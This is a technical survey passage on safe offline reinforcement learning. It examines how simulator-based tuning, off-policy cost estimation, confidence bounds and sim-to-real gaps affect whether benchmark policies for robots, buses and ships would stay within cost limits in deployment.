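Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators*, argue that researchers should state what they use a simulator for. Sometimes the simulator is the problem to be solved, as when someone wants the best possible Go player or a controller for a simulated wastewater plant. In other research it is a proxy, a cheap substitute for an environment that the practitioner doesn't control. A simulator lets researchers run parallel copies, put the agent into any state, and repeat an action to see other outcomes. These are legitimate ways to solve a simulator, but using them makes it a poor proxy because nobody can do them in deployment.

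A task in which a car has to climb a hill demonstrates the value of resets. PPO learned a better policy when the car restarted from random states during the first two million steps, and the policy kept its advantage after these restarts stopped.

An offline learner can't use resets this way, but its designers rely on them when tuning it. Every test episode starts with an undamaged robot in a new layout, whatever the previous candidate policy did. In a real warehouse, someone could return the robot to its starting point, but the shelf it knocked over would still be broken.

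A more serious problem for offline benchmarks is that researchers who search for good settings keep the best run and discard the rest. Vandergrift and colleagues object that the consequences of a bad configuration in deployment cannot be undone. In their thought experiment, a researcher adapts Rainbow, a game-playing agent with 25 hyperparameters, to a new game by running it for a million steps at each value of each sensitive hyperparameter. Rainbow uses no special simulator features, but this tuning makes it better suited to solving simulators than to learning in deployment.

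The same objection applies to DSRL's grid searches. It needs qualifying, since companies also run pilots and drop the versions that fail, but they bear the consequences of those failures, whereas a researcher using a simulator doesn't.

Vandergrift and colleagues also generally prefer to score an agent by the reward it earns while learning, rather than pausing to test a frozen policy, because exploration has real effects in deployment. They accept that some researchers may want to know how good a fixed policy is, as long as those researchers define that setting clearly. Their general preference transfers less well to offline learning, because the policies in DSRL are already frozen and don't explore, so test rollouts measure the behaviour a user would get.

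They also consider the view that researchers should work as fast as possible in simulation and deal with the gaps later. They reply that even then, researchers need to disclose which parts of their work rely on a simulator. Liu and colleagues already do this for DSRL's tuning.

### The unsafe cost of tuning

Outside a simulator, every tuning rollout could cause harm. If candidate j averages C_j unsafe steps over n_j trial episodes, the search costs

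$$\sum_j n_j C_j$$

unsafe steps. Suppose an operator tries five robots for 20 episodes each, and they average 60, 45, 25, 15 and 5 hazard steps. The search costs 3,000 hazard steps. If the operator chooses the robot that averages 15, it will take 200 episodes of normal use to add as many again. At a limit of 20, its normalised cost is 0.75, and none of the 3,000 steps counts towards that score.

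Tomilin and colleagues have a measure in *CRAX* that could help, although they designed it for online training. Let Ĉ(t) be the average cost return after t training steps, with training running from T₀ to T₁. The cumulative violation is

$$\frac{1}{\kappa\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\bigl(\hat C(t)-\kappa,\,0\bigr)\,dt .$$

A value of 0.5 means that the cost exceeded the limit by an average of 50% over training. Unlike Ray and colleagues' cost rate, this measure counts only cost above the limit.

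Tomilin and colleagues calculated cumulative violation for four constrained online algorithms. On a task where a humanoid robot moves forward under a speed limit, all four ended within the cost limit, but only FOCOPS had stayed within it throughout training. P3O's average overshoot was larger than the cost limit itself. Across the eight tasks, P3O was the quickest on average to reach high reward but had the highest cumulative violation on seven, and a table of final scores would show neither result.

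Like the cost rate, the measure is zero for offline training. An evaluator could apply it to tuning by averaging over trial episodes instead of training steps. In the example with five robots, the excesses over the limit of 20 are 40, 25, 5, 0 and 0. They average 14, which gives a cumulative violation of 0.70.

Because this is an average, it doesn't reflect how many robots were tried. An operator who tried 200 robots with the same mix of costs would also get 0.70, but after 40 times as many hazard steps, so the total number of hazard steps should be reported too. *CRAX*'s figures similarly leave out violations during its hyperparameter sweeps, because they cover only the training runs behind the main results.

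### Why researchers still tune in simulation

Without tuning, the ranking of algorithms can depend on their default settings. In *CRAX*'s Push task, Tomilin and colleagues lowered a setting that limits how far the policy can change in one update from 0.3 to 0.1. This raised the rewards of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, moving them from behind FOCOPS to ahead of it.

In the same sweeps, three constrained methods kept their cost close to the limit with most settings, and tuning affected their safety less than their reward. This may not hold for offline algorithms, which can't observe their own cost during training and correct it.

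Choosing settings without a simulator would also add a source of error, because a good algorithm could lose when the selection method picks a bad candidate. Liu and colleagues' decision is therefore sensible for a benchmark meant to measure what each algorithm can achieve, as long as each one gets a similar search.

This defence works better for rankings than for safe labels. If every method has 20 candidates and similar measurement noise, luck lowers all the cost scores by about the same amount and barely changes their order. But the pass mark stays at 1, so the same luck can make unsafe policies pass.

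A stricter test would tune on some tasks and then run a single policy on another. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov report that two earlier offline benchmarks did this. With DSRL, a researcher might choose settings on the Goal tasks and score them on the Push tasks. A user with no simulator has to choose from the recorded data alone, as in *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a paper on when to hold buses at stops.

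## Estimating reward and cost from recorded data alone

A hospital that can't run its candidate policies in a simulator can still estimate their returns from its treatment records. This is called off-policy evaluation because the data come from other policies. In the formulas below, π is the policy being evaluated and β is the behaviour policy, the rule or mixture of rules that chose the recorded actions. To estimate cost instead of reward, each method replaces the recorded reward r with the recorded cost c.

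### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gives more weight to recorded episodes that π would have produced more often than β did. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, write the probability of an episode as a product of the probabilities of its starting state, its actions, and the states and rewards that followed. Only the action probabilities depend on the policy, so everything else cancels in the ratio of π's probability to β's:

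$$\rho(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t\mid s_t)} .$$

The estimates from n recorded episodes are then

$$\hat R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho(\tau_i)\,R(\tau_i),\qquad \hat C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho(\tau_i)\,C(\tau_i).$$

Suppose each episode involves one decision. The recorded robots went left 80% of the time, averaging 10 hazard steps, and right 20% of the time, averaging 30, for an overall average of 14. A new policy goes each way half the time. Weighting the left episodes by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and the right ones by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 gives an estimated cost of 20, which is the new policy's true average.

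Over many decisions, the weights can become very large or very small. A ratio of 1.05 per step multiplies to about 17,000 over 200 steps, while a ratio of 0.95 shrinks to about 0.00004. A few episodes then largely determine the estimate. A common remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which keeps the estimate within the range of the recorded returns. But if one episode out of 2,022 has a weight of 17,000 and the rest have a weight of 1, that episode gets about 90% of the total weight. If it had no hazard steps and the others averaged 40, the estimated cost would be about 4.

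Importance sampling also can't evaluate actions that β never took. If no recorded robot passed a hazard zone on the right, there is no episode to reweight for a policy that does. The tester needs β's action probabilities too, but DSRL's datasets record only the actions. The tester would have to estimate the probabilities from the actions of a mixture of policies that seven different algorithms produced.

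### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) avoids the long product by learning how much reward and cost will follow each action if π makes all the later choices. It starts from arbitrary estimates and repeatedly updates them on recorded steps:

$$Q_r(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\left[Q_r(s',a')\right],\qquad Q_c(s,a)\leftarrow c+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\left[Q_c(s',a')\right].$$

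Here s′ is the recorded next state and γ is the discount factor. The estimated return of π is the average of Q over the starting states, with π choosing the first action. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which introduced CPQ, points out that such updates rely on a single recorded next state because a dataset rarely contains every possible outcome of an action.

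The method is weakest when π chooses an action a′ that the dataset doesn't contain. The network's value for a′ is then an extrapolation, and the updates carry any error in it back to earlier states. If every update puts the cost too low by b, the final estimate is too low by b/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.005 per update grows to 0.5.

How serious an error of 0.5 is depends on the cost limit. The benchmark adds up cost without discounting, so the limit must first be converted to a discounted one. Gazi and colleagues explain that discounting is equivalent to ending the episode with probability 1 − γ after every step. With γ = 0.99, the average length is 100 steps, compared with 1,000 in the Goal task. A limit of 20 unsafe steps, spread evenly over the episode, therefore becomes a discounted limit of about 2, and the error is about a quarter of that.

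The conversion is accurate only when costs are spread evenly over time. A robot that spends its first 20 steps in a hazard zone has a discounted cost of 18.2, about nine times the converted limit, while one that spends its last 20 steps there has a discounted cost of about 0.001. Both have a total cost exactly equal to the real limit, so even a perfect estimate of discounted cost can lead to the wrong conclusion about whether a robot stays within that limit.

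Doubly robust estimators start from learned values and use importance ratios to correct those values' errors on recorded steps. The estimate is right on average if either the values or the ratios are right, but long products of ratios can still make it very noisy.

### Stationary-distribution correction

Another way to avoid the product is to reweight single steps instead of episodes. Let d^π(s, a) be the share of its discounted time that π spends taking action a in state s, and d^D(s, a) the share of the dataset that consists of such steps. The correction and the resulting estimates are

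$$w(s,a)=\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)},\qquad \hat R=\frac{\mathbb{E}_D\left[w\,r\right]}{1-\gamma},\qquad \hat C=\frac{\mathbb{E}_D\left[w\,c\right]}{1-\gamma}.$$

Nobody knows d^π in advance, but it has to satisfy a balance condition:

$$d^\pi(s')=(1-\gamma)\,\mu_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,d^\pi(s,a),$$

where μ₀ is the distribution of starting states and P the transition probabilities. The time spent in a state must match the number of arrivals there, whether from the start or from other states. Methods such as DualDICE search for weights that satisfy this condition on the recorded steps. They don't need β's action probabilities, but the search typically pits two networks against each other, which can make training unstable. It also fails for states that π visits and the dataset lacks, since no finite weight can turn zero records into some.

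An error in w can distort the cost estimate much more than the reward estimate. Suppose 40 in every 1,000 recorded steps are unsafe and π would have 24. Ignoring discounting, the correct weight for unsafe steps is 0.6. If the learned weight is 0.45, the estimated cost is 18 instead of 24, and the policy appears to satisfy a limit of 20. The weights on the safe steps rise by less than 1% to compensate, so the reward estimate hardly changes if the robot earns its reward evenly over those steps.

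### Learned models of the environment

The remaining approach is to build a substitute simulator from the records. A network learns to predict the next state, reward and cost, and the tester then runs π in it K times:

$$\hat R=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat r\left(\hat s_t^{\,k},a_t^k\right),\qquad \hat C=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat c\left(\hat s_t^{\,k},a_t^k\right).$$

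This gives undiscounted totals and whole episodes, so the tester can also look at the worst episodes. But each predicted state is the input for the next prediction, so errors add up. If the model misplaces the robot by one millimetre per step, always in the same direction, its predicted position is 20 centimetres off after 200 steps. A path that clips a hazard zone may then appear to miss it.

Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, try to detect such errors by training several models on the same data. Their method, SOReL, runs the policy in every model and takes the median return as its estimate, and the spread of the returns indicates how far to trust it. They tune the models so that the average prediction error is small and roughly equal to the disagreement between models. If the error is much larger than the disagreement, the models agree more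 closely than their accuracy justifies. However, they measure the error on recorded steps, so in regions without records only disagreement can reveal a problem, and it may fail to do so because models trained on the same data may make the same mistake.

Fellows and colleagues chose the median because a few unusually optimistic or pessimistic models barely affect it. For cost, the median can hide high predictions from a minority of models, as the interquartile mean can. If seven out of ten models predict no hazard steps and three predict 100, the median is 0 and the mean is 30. They also allow lower quantiles of the return as a more cautious choice. For cost, the cautious choice would be an upper quantile.

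All four approaches also assume that the recorded state contains everything that influenced both the action and the outcome. If physicians gave a strong drug mainly to patients who looked very ill, but didn't record how the patients looked, the drug will seem more harmful than it is.

### Why cost errors do more damage

A cost estimate has to be accurate in absolute terms, while a reward estimate only has to correctly rank policies or, as *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out, single actions. At a limit of 20, a driver with 26 hazard steps passes if the estimate is 25% too low, and the careful driver with 15 fails if it is 40% too high. Running more episodes reduces the noise in a simulator test, but more training on the same records doesn't remove bias caused by missing data.

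Liu and colleagues attribute the erratic behaviour of the Q-learning methods in DSRL's results (BCQ-Lag, BEAR-Lag and CPQ) to such errors. CPQ was unsafe on some tasks and too conservative on others. On the four Button tasks it earned the highest reward of the seven algorithms, between 0.37 and 0.69, but its cost was 3.2 to 12.5 times the limit. On the nine driving tasks its cost was at most 0.08 and its reward was always negative.

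The pattern fits the diagnosis, but final scores can't confirm it without a comparison of each policy's estimated and measured cost. COptiDICE, which works by distribution correction, was also inconsistent, so the problem isn't limited to Q-learning. It also occurs outside offline learning. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li and Kooij (2026) name biased cost estimates as one cause of violations in methods that reuse old data but still explore.

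One response is to make the estimates deliberately pessimistic. Tao and colleagues raise cost estimates and lower reward estimates for actions that are unsafe or unlike the data. This may well produce a safer policy, but the inflated figure no longer estimates the policy's actual cost. *Don't Trade Off Safety* trains several cost networks and compares an upper confidence bound on their estimates with the limit. For example, if five networks estimate 14, 16, 18, 20 and 22 unsafe steps, their mean of 18 is within a limit of 20, but the mean plus one standard deviation is 21.2, which exceeds it. The paper acknowledges that this leaves fewer policies to choose from.

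### Upper bounds and refusals

A high-confidence upper bound is a stricter tool than a pessimistic estimate because it comes with a stated error probability δ. Take n independent episodes whose costs, after any importance weighting, lie between 0 and b. Hoeffding's inequality states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$C(\pi)\le\hat C+b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

DSRL's dataset for the easier Goal task with the simplest robot has 2,022 episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Even if π had produced all of them, so that every weight was 1, the margin at 95% confidence would be 27 unsafe steps, so no policy could pass at a limit of 20, even with no recorded unsafe steps. Reducing the margin to five steps would require about 60,000 episodes.

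Bounds that use the measured spread are tighter. With a standard deviation of 20 steps, the empirical Bernstein bound has a margin of about 5.5, so a policy that averages 14 would pass. But if the importance weights can reach 10, then b is 10,000 and one term of that bound alone exceeds 42 steps. The bounds also assume that the episodes are a random sample of some policy's behaviour. DSRL's episodes aren't, because the density filter removed some according to their totals.

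COptiDICE builds a bound of a different kind into training. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 and observed that a constraint on the estimated cost alone often led to violations when they ran the policy. They therefore constrain the highest cost that is consistent with a slightly different dataset. Leaving out the balance conditions that the altered data must also satisfy, this is

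$$\hat C_{\text{upper}}=\max_{q:\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\hat p)\le\epsilon}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_q\left[w\,c\right]}{1-\gamma},$$

where p̂ is the distribution of recorded steps, q an alternative distribution, and D_KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q departs from p̂. Suppose all weights are 1 and 20 in 1,000 steps are unsafe. With ε = 0.001 the worst alternative has about 27 unsafe steps, and with ε = 0.01 about 43.

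The designer chooses ε, so the bound has a known probability of error only if ε is based on the amount of data and the weights w are correct. In DSRL, COptiDICE's average cost was still 2.55 to 2.77 times the limit in all three suites.

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines*, let the algorithm decline to return a policy. It splits the data in two and uses one part to find a promising candidate. On the other part, it calculates a high-confidence upper bound on the candidate's unsafe behaviour. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found". The guarantee is

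$$P\left(\text{the algorithm returns a policy with } C(\pi)>\kappa\right)\le\delta .$$

A refusal means that the data are too limited to support this policy, though a safe one may still exist. The user then keeps the existing procedure or collects more data. Testing candidates on the same held-out data until one passes would void the guarantee, just as repeated simulator tests inflate a score. DSRL's scores don't allow for refusals, since every algorithm must produce a policy for every task.

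*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) describes a method that selects recorded behaviour for a policy to learn from, with a certificate that can reject the selection. A test on a Hopper task shows the kind of unsafe cost that rejection can prevent. Unsafe data had contaminated the selection, and researchers narrowed it to the top half without checking the certificate. The average cost rose to 82, and to 289 with one seed.

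### How well offline estimates rank policies

Choosing among candidate policies requires less accurate estimates than judging whether a policy is safe, because the estimates only have to rank the candidates roughly correctly. Fellows and colleagues tested this with TOReL, which uses SOReL's learned models to choose settings for other algorithms. TOReL uses the predicted return as a score that should rise with the true return, without assuming that the prediction is accurate.

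They applied TOReL to IQL, ReBRAC and two algorithms that learn a model themselves, and compared its predictions with returns from rollouts. On 18 of 28 tuning tasks, the two had a strong and statistically significant correlation, which they define as a coefficient above 0.5 with p below 0.05. On ten of these tasks, five datasets each for IQL and ReBRAC, they also tried standard estimators:

| Estimator | Tasks with a strong, significant correlation (of 10) |
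|---|---|
| TOReL | 6 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 4 |
| Importance sampling | 1 |
| Doubly robust | 1 |
| DualDICE | 0 |

TOReL leads FQE by only two tasks, but the other three estimators were nearly useless here. The standard estimators used settings tuned online in an earlier benchmark, so they might have done better with settings chosen for these tasks. In practice they would need such tuning too, which a user without a simulator couldn't do.

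The settings TOReL chose did at least as well in rollouts as those chosen by any of the four standard estimators. Jackson and colleagues' trial-based search needed between 5,000 and 36,000 steps of online experience to match TOReL's choices on four datasets, and on a fifth it did not match them within its budget. The comparison of chosen settings already involved about 2,000 experiments, so Fellows and colleagues did not repeat the runs, and the results have no error bars.

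SOReL also predicted returns more accurately than FQE. Its average absolute error was 120 on HalfCheetah and 70 on Hopper, compared with 470 and 550 for FQE. The HalfCheetah figures cover only the dataset sizes at which SOReL's own diagnostic indicated reliable models, and Fellows and colleagues had collected the data to cover a wide range of behaviour. With little data, SOReL tended to underestimate returns. Fellows and colleagues consider this desirable where safety matters, but underestimating cost in the same way would be dangerous.

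*From Observation to Intervention* tests a simpler method on a bus route with 43 stops in Chengdu. A policy decides how long to hold each bus at a stop so that buses don't bunch together. Shen, Bi and colleagues trained policies with many different settings on records of buses running without such control. Each policy was trained with a critic, a network that estimates returns. They ranked the policies by the average value their critics predicted at the end of training, then ran each policy for 100 simulated morning peaks.

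The rank correlation between predicted and simulated returns was 0.67. All the critics underestimated the return, probably because the uncontrolled records mostly show poor service, but this did little harm to the ranking. Much of the correlation may come from the easy distinction between clear failures and good policies, since the policies formed these two clusters.

Shen and colleagues propose running the five policies with the highest predicted values on the real route, one per day, and keeping the best. In the simulator, these five compared with the best policy overall as follows:

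| Policy | Variation in the time between buses (seconds) | Average holding time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Best overall | 96 | 28 |
| Selected | 98 | 28 |
| Selected | 111 | 18 |
| Selected | 113 | 44 |
| Selected | 117 | 17 |
| Selected | 125 | 15 |

One of the five policies is nearly as good as the best, but another holds buses for 44 seconds on average and still runs a less regular service than the policy that holds them for 18 seconds. Trying both policies is acceptable on a bus route but might not be in a hospital. The test is also easier than a real one because the same simulator, which Shen and colleagues had fitted to GPS data, generated the training records and scored the policies.

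### Tests that involve cost

Neither study evaluates a separate cost estimate. The "safe" in SOReL (Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning) refers to predictable returns, and the bus study combines regular service and short holding times in a single reward. Other experiments use cost estimates but assess them by the resulting policies, without comparing estimated costs with measured ones.

*Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one such experiment with CAPS. At each step, CAPS discards proposed actions whose estimated cost exceeds the limit and chooses the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. Performance was comparable to the original when FQE was used only for the reward estimates. When FQE was also used for cost, the estimates frequently ruled out all the actions, and CAPS fell back on the one with the lowest estimated cost.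 The policy became overly conservative and earned little reward.

They suspect estimation errors, which would fit the view that cost is harder to estimate usefully than reward. But exact estimates could have had a similar effect, because FQE calculates an action's cost as if the same policy makes all later choices, whereas CAPS can switch to a more cautious policy at the next step.

*Certified Safety Curation* tested learned models in a similar way. Researchers gave a value network the true cost labels and used a set of learned models to score the predicted results of different actions. With a cost limit of 25, the resulting policies had average costs of 31.5 on the easier Goal task with the simplest robot, and 39.5 with the car and 49.6 with the simplest robot on the harder Goal task. In the last case, the policy earned about twice the reward of the paper's own selection method (12.2 against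 6.2), at almost twice the permitted cost.

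## What simulator scores say about deployment

An operator who reads that a policy averages 15 hazard steps in a simulator wants to know what it will do on a warehouse floor. The usual inference is that a policy that stays under its cost limit in the simulator will also stay under it in the world. This requires a match between simulator and world in four respects:

- Dynamics: an action has the same effect in both.
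- Situations: layouts, traffic and people appear as often in one as in the other.
- Sensors: the policy receives the same observations in the same state.
- Cost: the same events count, and somebody can detect them.

If all four match, only sampling error separates the simulator's score from the real average.

DSRL scores don't test any of these premises, because the same simulator is used to produce a policy's training data and to evaluate the policy. The robots in the training data and the robot being tested brake on the same simulated floor and detect hazards with the same simulated sensors. Someone deploying a policy has data from the real world and, at best, a simulator built to resemble it, and DSRL doesn't include the mismatch between the two.

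Gazi and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning has tended to succeed where an accurate simulator was available and the environment changed little. Their example is an agent that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo. The agent trained in the game and then raced in it with a fixed policy, so its training and deployment conditions were almost the same.

### A slightly longer braking distance

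Suppose the simulated robot needs 0.30 metres to stop, and its policy brakes 0.32 metres from a hazard zone. The robot averages 18 hazard steps per episode, all from tight corners, so its normalised cost at a limit of 20 is 0.90. The warehouse floor is smoother, so the real robot needs 0.33 metres to stop. It stops one centimetre inside the zone and spends two steps there before it backs out. With five such stops per episode, its average cost rises to 28 and its normalised cost to 1.40.

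The reward hardly changes. If each stop causes a four-step delay, the robot loses 20 of its 1,000 steps, or 2%. It then reaches about 13.7 goals on average instead of 14, and its normalised reward falls from 0.56 to 0.55.

A short delay reduces reward only slightly, but the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the unsafe zone. Training under a cost limit also tends to leave little margin, because when safety and reward conflict, the best policy incurs as much cost as the limit allows.

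Errors in the two directions also do not cancel out. Suppose the robot needs 0.27 metres to stop on half of the real floors and 0.33 on the other half, so that the simulator's 0.30 is correct on average. The shorter stopping distance does not lower the cost, because the robot already stopped outside the zone in the simulator. The average cost is therefore 23, still over the limit.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, bound how far such differences can raise the cost:

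$$J_C(\pi)\le \tilde J_C(\pi)+\frac{c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_0+\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

Here J_C is the policy's expected discounted cost in the world, J̃_C is the same quantity in the simulator, and c_max is the highest cost of a single step. On a scale from 0 to 1, ε₀ measures the mismatch in starting states and ε_T measures the mismatch in transitions.

With γ = 0.99, a maximum cost of 1, identical starting states and ε_T = 0.001, the second term is 9.9. A limit of 20 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode corresponds to a discounted limit of about 2. To guarantee that limit, ε_T would have to be about 0.0002 or less, even for a policy with no cost in the simulator. The bound covers the worst case, in which the robot incurs cost at every step after it first departs from the simulated path. Most departures are less harmful than that, but the bound still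 cannot guarantee that a policy meets the limit when the simulator is right 99.9% of the time.

### Profiting from a simulator's errors

Nobody was looking for the simulator's error in the braking example, but a search for high scores can find such errors and favour the policies that depend on them. Suppose simulated tyres never slip. A slow policy averages 16 hazard steps in the simulator and 17 in the real world. A fast policy averages 14 in the simulator but 30 in the real world, where it slides into hazard zones. In the simulator, the fast policy has both higher reward and lower cost. Running more test episodes won't correct this, since every episode uses the same false physics.

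An offline learner doesn't act in the simulator while it trains, but its policy can still depend on the simulator's errors. Online algorithms that trained in the simulator produced most of DSRL's recordings, so the data can include behaviour that exploits those errors. Tuning by rollouts in the simulator can then favour policies that copy this behaviour. Such behaviour counts as skill in DSRL because the benchmark tests policies only in the same simulator.

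### Changed sensors and situations

A sensor that places the hazard zone three centimetres too far away has much the same effect as a longer braking distance. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) found that an attacker can make the optimal policies for many safe reinforcement learning problems unsafe by carefully altering the observations. Standard attacks from ordinary reinforcement learning didn't always work, so the team, several of whom later helped make DSRL, designed one attack that maximises cost and another that maximises reward.

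Raising the reward can be an attack because, when the cost limit is what keeps a policy from earning more reward, extra reward usually comes with extra cost. An operator who watches only the reward would see a robot doing unusually well. These attacks are designed to do damage, so they show what harm sensor errors can cause, but not how often ordinary noise causes it.

A change in the situation can matter as much. DSRL's driving tasks combine three kinds of road with three densities of traffic. On the medium roads, CDT's cost is 0.75 times the limit in average traffic and 2.41 times the limit in dense traffic, even though it was trained on a separate dataset for each density. Staying under the limit in average traffic is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm will do so in dense traffic.

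This premise is harder to satisfy when the system interacts with people. Gazi and colleagues discuss systems that send health prompts to a phone, where the users in a new deployment may differ from those in the last one, and technology changes the relationships in the data within a few years. A simulator that fits old records perfectly can therefore be out of date. Users can also remove the app after too many badly timed prompts, and the simulator's cost must include this harm for its score to be informative about deployment. In deployment, somebody also has to detect the costly events that a simulator reports automatically.

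### Tests on a race car and a walking robot

Domain randomisation is the common remedy for uncertain dynamics. Engineers train the policy in many versions of the simulator with different physical settings, hoping that the real machine resembles some of them. For a constrained task, the algorithm usually keeps the average cost over these versions within the limit. The average can meet the limit even when the cost in one version is far above it, and the real machine may be close to that version.

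*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) took policies trained only in simulation and tested each one in five trials on a remote-controlled race car or ten on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. With plain domain randomisation, policies that met the cost limit in simulation exceeded it by a wide margin on both machines. On the Go1, this happened with two learning algorithms.

SPiDR adds a penalty wherever the simulators disagree. At each step, several versions predict the next state from the same state and action, and the training cost becomes

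$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\sum_j \mathrm{Var}\left(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\right),$$

where s′_{i,j} is the j-th component of the next state predicted by version i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the versions disagree about where a braking robot will stop, braking close to a hazard zone becomes expensive, and the policy learns to brake earlier.

Policies trained with SPiDR met the safety limit on both the Go1 robot and the car. On the Go1, they lost about as much reward as the plain randomisation policies when moved from simulation to hardware, so the two methods' rewards stayed close. Their safety results were the same in simulation, but only SPiDR met the limit on the robot. On the car, SPiDR also earned more reward than plain randomisation, whose faster policies often overshot the target.

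A third method, RAMU, followed commands in 12% of its Go1 trials and fell in the rest, though it ran with default settings. SPiDR's policies never fell. But a policy that completes ten trials without a fall could, at 95% confidence, fall in up to 26% of future trials.

As and colleagues prove that SPiDR's policies are safe in the real world if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the true mismatch. Simulated data alone can't show that the penalty is large enough. If every version of the simulator leaves out the same effect, such as a loose wheel, their predictions agree and the penalty stays small. A larger penalty weight λ gives more protection, but it also keeps the policy away from places that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation.

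These experiments give direct evidence about how policies transfer from simulators to the real world, but the policies learned by trial and error in simulators. The experiments don't show how policies learned from a fixed dataset would transfer.

### Real records of ships

Brahmanage and Kumar tested BCRL on real-world data covering about two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait, a crowded waterway. The policy earns a reward of 100 for reaching its destination and incurs a cost of 1 for coming within 555 metres of another vessel, which the paper calls a close-quarters situation.

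No policy steered a real ship, although the paper calls this a real-world task. The tests ran in ShipNaviSim, a simulator built from the same kind of records. In each test, one ship follows the learned policy while the others replay their recorded tracks. The evaluation used the most congested fifth of the scenarios, with three seeds and 100 episodes per seed.

The table compares BCRL with CAPS and with LSPC and CCAC, two methods that first train a generative model of the recorded behaviour. The first two columns of figures give each method's average normalised cost in two DSRL suites, and the rest come from the ship test:

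| Method | Safety-Gymnasium cost | MetaDrive cost | Close-quarters rate | Destination reached | Average distance from the captain's track |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCRL | 0.57 | 0.81 | 26% | 88% | 52 m |
| CAPS | 0.76 | 0.54 | 23% | 73% | 87 m |
| LSPC | 1.10 | 1.24 | 17% | 23% | 252 m |
| CCAC | 3.18 | 0.07 | 11% | 0% | 371 m |

The captains had a close-quarters rate of 30%. Brahmanage and Kumar call BCRL's reduction to 26% meaningful, but the evidence for it is weak. If the rate is a share of episodes and the 300 episodes are independent, the 95% confidence interval for BCRL's rate runs from about 21% to 31%, which includes the captains' rate. The stronger result is that BCRL reached its destination most often while staying closest to what the captains did.

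The benchmark's ranking partly carried over to deployment. Among the four methods' safe results, BCRL and CAPS have the highest average rewards in both DSRL suites, and they also reached their destinations most often. However, the methods' order by close-quarters rate was the reverse of their order by cost in Safety-Gymnasium. LSPC and CCAC rarely or never reached their destinations, so their low close-quarters rates are not a reason to prefer them.

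The simulator also allowed CCAC's ships to average 21.4 metres per second (about 42 knots), which is nearly five times the captains' speed and faster than cargo ships and tankers sail. CCAC's close-quarters rate was therefore measured on voyages that could not take place.

Replay introduces a further error because the recorded captains were reacting to the ship that the policy now replaces. Their ships repeat the same manoeuvres wherever the new ship goes and never give way to it. This may matter little when the new ship is 52 metres from the original track, but at 371 metres the traffic is responding to a ship that is no longer there. The test therefore shows that BCRL can learn from real records, but not how other captains would respond to it.

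### Wider tests and simulator ensembles

Held-out layouts are the easiest way to make a simulator test harder. The Goal task draws a new layout for every episode, but from the same generator that produced the training data. A tester could add more hazards, or test a policy in dense traffic after training it in sparse traffic. The tester could also vary the braking distance from 0.27 to 0.36 metres to find where the robot in the example exceeds its limit. These tests cover only the changes that the tester anticipates.

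An ensemble of simulators addresses uncertainty about a simulator's settings. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) resample a limited dataset many times, fit a simulator to each sample, and choose the candidate algorithm with the best average performance across the simulators. In one experiment, the dataset had 25 recorded choices between two options, and the selected algorithm then made 5,000 choices. It lost less reward on average than an algorithm selected with a single simulator, and its results varied less.

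The candidates in that study keep learning after deployment, and the score is reward, not cost.

The more basic restriction, which Guo and colleagues state, is that the data and the deployment come from the same environment. The spread of their ensemble reflects only the shortage of data and vanishes as the data grow. After a thousand recorded stops on a dry floor, every simulator would predict a braking distance near 0.30 metres, and the spread would not show that the robot needs 0.40 metres on a wet floor.

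Measurements from the real machine can reduce that kind of mismatch. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) describes a policy that adjusts to an estimate of the real system's properties. The policy's cost exceeds the limit by at most a constant times the expected error of that estimate. This is a reason to measure braking on the actual floor before relying on the simulator. However, the constant depends on how sharply the cost changes and may be large near a hazard zone.

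### Trials in stages

Tangri and Calliess propose a method, Dejavu, for checking a new policy before it acts in the real world. Dejavu requires a policy that is already operating safely. A simulator produces a candidate replacement, which Dejavu evaluates by importance sampling on the existing policy's real episodes. It weights each step's cost using only the actions up to that step.

Dejavu uses these weighted costs to calculate an upper confidence bound that holds for every number of episodes at once. The operator can therefore check the bound after each batch and install the candidate as soon as the bound is within the limit. A poor simulator produces candidates that fail or need more data, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee.

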